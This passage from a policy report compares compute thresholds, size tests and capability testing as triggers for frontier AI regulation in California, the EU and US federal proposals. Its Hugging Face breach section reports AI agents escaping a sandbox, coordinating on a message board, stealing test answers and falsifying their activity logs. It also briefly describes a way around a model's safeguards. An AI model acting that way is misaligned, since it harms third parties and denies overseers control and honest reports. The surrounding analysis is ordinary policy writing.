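The EU's wider method of counting, which adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data, would barely change this. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. That would bring the total to 6.4 × 10^24, still below the line. Training the teacher usually takes much more compute, but the student's developer does not have to include it.

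Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. At that upper limit, a model distilled with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25. They recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of that size when they apply a threshold.

A distilled model may lack some of its teacher's abilities. It also always comes after its teacher, so distillation better explains how smaller developers catch up than how Anthropic could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP.

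### Building on another developer's model

A company can skip pre-training by starting from an open-weight model. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #161 Part 1* that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, looked like the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 with added reinforcement learning.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls on AI chips, puts the typical compute for fine-tuning at under 1 per cent of pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1 per cent is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $475,000 at the speed Meta achieved and a rent of $1.80 an hour per chip. A heavy fine-tuning programme using 15 per cent, or 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $7 million. Both amounts of compute are below the EU's one-third limit, so neither company would have a provider's duties in Europe. In California, both finished models would be well below 10^26 FLOP.

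How much a company gains this way is less certain. Pistillo and Villalobos report a general view that fine-tuning usually refines the abilities a model already has, with the largest gains in narrow tasks. They found that fine-tuning improved a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. These figures predate most reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning has brought much larger gains. Narrow gains can also be dangerous, for example if they make a model better at breaking into computers.

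### Growing a model in stages

Developers can enlarge a trained model and continue training it instead of starting from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this method, called model expansion, saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch would then take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, all below the American threshold.

It can also be unclear where one model ends and the next begins. President Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards 10^26, so a developer could have stopped training just short of the line and called the rest of the work fine-tuning. SB 53, which California passed after Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, mostly closes that gap by counting the later work too. It still doesn't cover a model whose total compute is below the line, as in the example of expansion.

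Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a FLOP threshold gives companies a reason to make models that fall just under it but are no less dangerous. That could happen, but the better-documented cases can be explained without that motive. A rule against deliberate evasion would not cover a company that needed less compute because its researchers had found a better method.

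### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their best models themselves before anyone else can. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicts that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, had become capable enough that it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger.

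Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and lets only its own researchers use it. The model is below the American threshold, so the three state laws impose no duties for it. Its training compute is three times the European threshold, but the EU's duties for providers generally begin when a company places a model on the market.

The size of that gap is unsettled. The European Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, and *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis in which Matteo Pistillo concludes that the AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. If that reading prevails, the gap is small, though nobody has yet worked out how the duties would apply in practice. If it does not, a company could use a model above 10^25 FLOP for research for months before the act's duties began.

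The American laws cover internal use of models above 10^26 through the risk summaries that large frontier developers send to the state. California's rule on models kept inside a company is therefore clearer than the EU's but covers fewer models.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test.

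Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated, but had access only to the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 had joined the attack.

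At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That threshold was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

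Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the breach arguably did not fit the fourth category either. Nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the theft of test answers fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The first doubt is weaker now because METR's investigation found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but the second remains. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably have given the same result if they had been in force.

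McCandlish gives a different explanation. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the incident outside regulation. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, and the text in AGORA's collection merely encourages developers to report incidents involving other foundation models. If both of OpenAI's models were below 10^26, the company would have had no duty to report even if people had died.

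McCandlish may be right about the compute, but major labs usually keep their totals secret, and he had no access to OpenAI's total. The officials' reason holds whatever the total was, so lowering the compute threshold would not have made this breach reportable unless the state also widened the definition of an incident.

The state's November review, which Governor Newsom released after this and dozens of other incidents, recommends doing that. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting among the changes. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports a shorter deadline of 48 hours.

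If McCandlish is right about the compute, the vetoed SB 1047 might have missed the breach too. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and added a cost test of $100 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because the state had several ways to invoke it.

Europe has had similar trouble with incident reports, despite its lower threshold. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the act covers.

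### Missing a model or missing its developer

A threshold can miss a capable model or the company that made it. Under SB 53, it can miss a model even when the law plainly covers the company. No rule ends the company's status as a frontier developer, but nearly all its duties apply only to frontier models. The table shows a company with more than $500 million in revenue that trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, a better one with 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

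| Duty under SB 53 | Older model (1.5 × 10^26) | Newer, abler model (6 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report on release | Required | Not required |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Must include it | Need not include it |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Only encouraged |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Applies | Does not apply |

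The company's official filings would then describe the less important model. The company might well apply its framework to the newer model anyway, since the largest developers had such frameworks before the law required them, but the state could not penalise it for stopping. In Europe, both models would be above 10^25, and the company would have the same duties for each.

McCandlish's disclosure indicates that such failures are already common. They are hard for outsiders to notice because everyone counts the developer as a regulated company.

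The law also doesn't cover the developer if none of its runs passes 10^26. A company with $2 billion in revenue, a largest run of 8 × 10^25 operations and the best model in the world would have no duties under SB 53. This may have been close to reality when Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's and Google's models at the time were all below 10^26, though it had none for some of the newest. Both companies have had more than a year since then to start a run above the threshold, which would be enough to bring them under the law.

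It is hard to tell how many developers the law misses now. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California has no register of frontier developers that she could check.

Missing a developer is worse than missing only one of its models, because the state then has no framework to read and no right under the law to any information from that developer. When only a model is missed, officials at least know which company to ask, and other laws may help. In November, for example, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks.

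### Does the first filter still work?

Sara Hooker anticipated much of this in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her claim that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", from which she concluded that hard-coded thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her reasons was that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of many answers can greatly improve a model after training, and a threshold on training compute does not account for the improvement.

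Heim and Koessler replied that a crude first filter is good enough if it misses very few dangerous models. Their argument relied on the most capable general-purpose models needing the most compute.

For the American threshold, the evidence from 2026 favours Hooker. If most of one leading company's models are below 10^26, and some of them advanced the frontier, then the threshold is missing the kind of model its defenders agreed it must catch. The main evidence is one company's account of itself, but two other comparisons support it. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, and o3 outscored GPT-4.5 with a weaker base model.

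The European threshold has worked better. Several Claude models that the American laws don't cover are probably above 10^25, since McCandlish expects a threshold at that level to include more of them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which no American state can do. The threshold's weakness is that it also covers models from companies far from the frontier.

Hooker's broader doubt about compute has less support. McCandlish still calls compute an important basis of AI research, and OpenAI's recent gains have again come partly from pre-training. The economic half of Heim and Koessler's argument also still holds, because the companies that advanced the frontier in 2026 are among the richest buyers of computing, even if they no longer put most of it into one run. Compute is therefore still a reasonable way to find the developers who matter, but a much poorer way to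 decide which of their models to examine.

The faster algorithms improve, the more often regulators would have to revise a threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, cutting a threshold to a tenth makes up for about two years of progress. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the same cut makes up for less than seven months. *The Closing Window* adds that at some point no revision helps, such as when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

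## Would another trigger catch the right developers?

A trigger can miss developers whose models deserve scrutiny or burden developers whose models don't. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP mostly has the first problem, while the European threshold of 10^25 also has the second, because it covers companies far from the frontier. Companies, legislators and academics have proposed several alternatives, each of which would cover a different group of developers.

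### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, report on their risks at least every six months and bring in independent evaluators.

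The lower threshold is meant to catch efficient models that the state laws miss. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish was including post-training when he said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. California's broad way of counting compute would therefore not put those models over its threshold.

The size test is meant to exempt smaller developers. A start-up with $100 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have no duties under this proposal.

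For a company that passes the size test, the compute condition adds little. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million at the speed Meta achieved, or just over 1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. Almost any company of that size that trains general-purpose models will exceed the compute threshold. The condition mainly excludes rich companies that sell AI products without training large models, so Anthropic's proposal is close to a rule about companies.

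It also deals with the gap in which a company has duties for its older model but not for its better, more efficient one. The six-monthly risk report would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, however little compute it took, and any substantially riskier model that the developer uses internally.

#### The dispute with David Sacks

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold a hundred times lower would reach much less capable systems. Smaller firms and independent developers would then face costs that rich laboratories can absorb more easily. The Decoder's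 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports a broader charge he made a year earlier, that Anthropic was shaping regulation to suit itself.

Sacks's objection is a good one against a 10^25 threshold that applies to everybody, such as the European one. Epoch AI's list shows several developers just above that threshold that nobody counts among the leaders. But the framework requires both conditions, so the small firms Sacks describes would have no duties under it. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals. McCandlish's disclosure, made four days after Sacks spoke, also undermines the 10^27 figure, because some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier.

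The bill's wording matters more than the framework's, but it is less clear. Anthropic has given a draft federal bill to a small number of congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill's scope by citing the framework's two conditions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither account quotes the bill's definition of covered developers, so the protection for small developers can be confirmed only in the framework.

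Two weaker forms of the objection remain. Large companies could pass compliance costs on to the small firms that build on their models, and a later regulator could lower the size test. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, drew the second objection too, although its full licensing scheme applies only above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending. The first critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* concedes that the bill would not end open-source AI but condemns it because the regulator could move the thresholds.

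### A line that moves

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but one that moves with the frontier would not need a new law every few years. Kumar and Manning's version, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would keep the number of newly covered models at 14 to 16 a year. Developers that fell behind would automatically stop being covered.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would move in the wrong direction. It would rise as the largest runs grew, while better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 2.5 × 10^26. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered, even if it were the best in the world. The regulator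 would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly keep secret.

A person can move a line down as well as up, and proposals differ mainly in whom they trust to do it:

- The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, gave the job to a state agency from 2027. If the agency did nothing, the original definition stayed in force.
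- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would start at 10^26 and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Anthropic's framework asks an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with legal safeguards against overreach.

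Legislators are harder to capture than an agency, but they act much more slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a two-year delay in Congress leaves the threshold nine times too high. An agency could act within months, which is why developers fear it more.

### Revenue or research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should target companies rather than individual models. They first reject the two usual approaches, which are rules on how people use AI and rules on models. They argue that rules on use raise costs for customers, who then adopt less AI, so the rules burden developers too. They object to rules on models because a powerful AI system may combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on that software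 and on the computing power used to run it. They add that a rule that describes models by their compute goes out of date quickly, and they doubt that a regulator could keep it current.

A trigger based on the company would be steadier than one based on training compute. A rule that covers a developer would still apply if the developer switched from large pre-training runs to reinforcement learning, or chose not to release its best model. American law already regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast.

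Money is also easier to check than compute. Accountants audit revenue and research budgets, and listed companies publish them, while hardly any company publishes its training compute.

Size tests have their own problems, starting with what to measure. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, so Anthropic offers research spending as an alternative. Total revenue would also include a university's income from its hospital. Counting only revenue from AI would solve that, but companies could still argue about which products count as AI.

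California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. No evidence suggests that a company becomes dangerous at one figure rather than the other.

A proposed ballot measure in California tried to avoid choosing. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists six measures of scale:

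- a valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in AI revenue
- a training run above 10^26 FLOP
- more than 500 employees working on AI

According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also need a model above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define. A list of criteria is harder to evade than a single number. But each criterion gives a company near the cutoff something else to dispute, and the capability requirement would bring back the problems of testing.

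Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out narrow systems built for one task, and a size test would miss a small biology institute anyway. The two also have little influence over how others use the idea. Anthropic's draft bill targets large developers, but Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", Mowshowitz reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz himself objected to its weak enforcement and to its overriding of state laws. Ball now works at OpenAI, which any such rule would cover, but he wrote the paper before he joined.

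### Total research computing

A rule about single runs would miss a company that makes progress through many medium-sized runs and experiments, but its total research computing would reveal it. About half of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents went to research and training at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that half, about 850,000 H100-equivalents, would perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year. This is a hundred times the American threshold, even if no single run comes near that threshold.

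No law uses such a trigger. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year would take about 80,000 H100s running continuously, which would cost about $1.25 billion to rent at $1.80 an hour each. A threshold at that level would therefore cover much the same companies as Anthropic's test of $1 billion in research spending. Universities would fall below it, since the whole of JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, would perform only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. As chips got cheaper, though, the compute threshold would reach smaller companies.

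Some proposals go further and consider how much of the computing power goes to AI systems that do AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors and progress speeds up beyond anyone's control. McCandlish wants regulators to consider how fast AI is accelerating research as well as the size of single runs, IT之家 reports. California's November 2026 recommendations would require companies to report quarterly how they divide their computing power and let the state cap the share that goes to AI doing AI research, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

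*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could measure the share of its computing that goes to improving AI abilities. The company would log every job on its chips, with the user, chip type, time and the model or data involved. It would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into work that improves AI abilities and work that does not. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish it, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, 64 per cent of the computing goes to research that improves abilities, 19 per cent goes to serving customers, 7 per cent sits idle and the rest goes to safeguards and other work.

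The sorting is the weak step because, as Dean and Larsen admit, research that improves abilities is hard to define precisely, and a company under pressure could relabel jobs or run them on someone else's chips. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, which would be accurate enough for a cap.

However, the share of its chips that a company devotes to AI research cannot be used to decide which developers a rule should cover. A four-person start-up that uses AI agents to improve its only model might devote 90 per cent of its chips to AI research, while a large company with millions of customers might devote 30 per cent. The share works as a limit on companies that a size test has already picked out.

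### Naming the companies

Officials could list developers by name instead of defining which ones are covered. People in the field can name most of the leading developers, a listed company can't avoid the rules by staying below a threshold, and a list takes effect quickly. The White House accord of September 2026 works this way. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, so the list includes only companies that were willing to join.

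A compulsory list raises harder questions. In June 2026 the White House used export controls, with no threshold involved, to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. The stated reason was that there was a way around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the method was to ask the model to fix insecure code, and that this revealed weaknesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also found easily. The order covered neither of those models.

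Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, rejected a formal licensing system around that time and said of the administration, "We are not in the business of picking winners and losers." Mowshowitz replied in *AI #176 Part 2* that deciding each case ad hoc lets officials pick winners and losers on a whim. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because with a published threshold a company at least knows in advance what will bring it under the rules and has something to contest in court.

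Designation works better as an exception in a system with written criteria. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, which could catch a distilled or unusually efficient model if the Commission has people who notice it.

### Testing what models can do

Testing what a model can do is the most direct trigger if the concern is its capabilities. It treats a model the same whether its developer used a huge training run, a clever algorithm or outputs from another company's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, leaned toward this approach. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes a mix of benchmark results, effects such as the number of commercial users, and level of risk, with thresholds that officials can update. Anthropic's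 framework also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

A trigger based on capabilities requires somebody to test a model to find out whether the rules cover it. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. To catch every model the rules cover, a regulator would have to test all of these, and smaller models too, for risks from biology, hacking and loss of control. Open models released by universities would also need testing. The results would come too late for any duty that applies during training.

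A test also needs a standard of comparison, because a real ability can look alarming in isolation when rival models already have it, as the Fable episode shows. A capability threshold therefore has to change over time too, and deciding when an ability has become ordinary takes judgment.

### The same six cases

Six invented developers show how the triggers differ:

- **An efficient lab** earns $5 billion a year from AI, spends $5 billion on research and has the best model in the world, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
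- **A university consortium** has kept updating an open model until its total reached 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is well behind the frontier.
- **A distilling start-up** used 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on a leading model's outputs and came close to matching it. It earns $50 million a year and has spent $60 million in all.
- **A biology institute** trained a DNA model with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. The model deserves a safety check.
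- **A foreign lab** rented chips to train a strong general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, earns $200 million and sells access in the United States.
- **A secretive lab** earns $2 billion a year from AI, spends $3 billion on research and keeps its best model, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, for its own staff. The models it sells are all below 10^25.

The efficient lab and the secretive lab each use more than 10^27 FLOP a year for research, and the foreign lab uses 6 × 10^26. In the table, "spares" means the trigger correctly excludes a developer, and "burdens" means it creates needless work for one.

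| Trigger | Efficient lab | University consortium | Distilling start-up | Biology institute | Foreign lab | Secretive lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, as in California | Misses | Spares | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| 10^25 FLOP for everyone | Catches | Burdens | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if internal use counts |
| 10^25 FLOP for large developers (Anthropic) | Catches | Spares | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
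| A tenth of the largest known run (now 5 × 10^25) | Catches, narrowly | Spares | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if internal use counts |
| AI revenue above $500 million | Catches | Spares | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Catches | Spares | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Research computing above 10^27 FLOP a year | Catches | Spares | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches |
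| Capability tests for every model | Catches | Burdens with testing | Catches | Catches if the tests cover biology | Catches if it submits | Catches if testers see internal models |
| A list of named companies | Catches | Spares | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Catches |

Among the triggers a regulator could apply without testing anything, Anthropic's and one based on research spending alone tie for best on these cases. They would differ on a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software. The spending trigger would cover it, but Anthropic's would do so only if the carmaker also trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

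Only capability tests would catch the distilling start-up. Its model cost about $7 million in compute, above the $5 million threshold for distilled models in the first version of New York's RAISE Act. But the duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total (Touma, 2026, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*), so the start-up would have had none. Sacks would object to a rule that put these duties on such a small company.

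The developer of the original model may be easier to reach than the distiller. Anthropic's framework calls for large developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models, and would give them a channel for reporting it to the regulator and to one another. Officials would learn from these reports which distilled models to look at, but only if someone noticed the distiller buying answers from the original model.

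The biology institute needs a rule of its own, such as the separate threshold for models trained on biological sequences in President Biden's revoked order. Size tests will never cover it, and a test of hacking or general reasoning would not measure what its DNA model can do.

A rule that catches the foreign lab covers it only on paper. The regulator would have to see the lab's accounts or compute records, and no law in force requires the cloud company that rents it chips to report the training run. Wiblin notes that California can, within limits, apply its rules to companies that do business in the state but are based elsewhere. He expects companies to challenge such rules in court for reaching beyond California's borders. A lab that sold nothing in the state and released its model as a free download would be even harder to reach.

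### Who could run the tests?

Capability tests need people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and most of them work for the companies whose models need testing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, acknowledges that frontier companies have much of the technical expertise. SB 53 accordingly lets the companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it. The state and the companies also hire from the same small group. Since working on the report, one author has moved to Anthropic and another to the California emergency-services office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI.

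Outside testers need access and time more than they need their own chips, because the developer can run the model on its machines while they send it tasks. But the developer then controls the access. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, complained of "limited access" in one such evaluation. Anthropic's framework would require developers to give evaluators their most capable models, unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to questions.

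Another problem is that labs could pay their evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would allow this as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. That rule would not stop a lab from hiring a more agreeable evaluator next time. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports.

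The simplest remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. California's panel recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself. Anthropic suggests in its framework that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, saying that the company was still thinking through how to prevent labs from shopping for evaluators.

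A government could also run the tests itself. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers above 10^26 FLOP give a testing programme in the Department of Energy their code, training data and model parameters on request. The department's national laboratories own some of the largest public supercomputers, including Frontier and El Capitan, so it could run a leading model without the developer's help. It would still need to hire testers and, like any public tester, would depend on politicians. In June 2026 the US government told CAISI, its existing AI testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #172*.

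Universities are a plausible source of testers. They cannot train a leading model, but examining one takes far less computing, and tenure makes it safer to publish an unwelcome result. They would need money and secure access to models, and those with large agreements with AI companies would have their own conflicts of interest. Even with their help, testers are in short supply. Wiblin reports that there are not yet enough qualified independent evaluators to audit every lab in depth.

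### California's November 2026 recommendations

California is the most likely place for a new trigger, and its plan would put much heavier duties on the developers covered, whatever trigger it uses. The state would set minimum safety standards, where companies now write their own, and licensed evaluators would monitor companies through training and release. In an emergency, officials could order a company to shut down a model immediately. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

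Accounts differ on who would have these duties. In a press release, the Governor of California promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier AI company. CalMatters mentions developers of large AI systems in connection with the shutdown plans. None of these descriptions includes a number.

The choice affects which of the six cases are covered. If the standards covered every AI developer doing business in California, they would reach the distilling start-up and the biology institute, but also a university group that released a small open model, for which independent testing at every stage of training would be far too much. If legislators instead kept SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, the university group would be exempt. But the efficient lab and the secretive lab, with no run above 10^26 FLOP, would also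 be exempt from the evaluators, the compute reports and the shutdown power.

Anthropic's two conditions would fall between those extremes, and SB 53's yearly review of its definitions gives legislators a chance to adopt something similar.

Legislators return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin notes that a law they pass next year would by default take effect in January 2028. It could take effect sooner with a two-thirds vote in both houses or through a special session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the proposals on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown, but did not mention the cap on AI research by AI.
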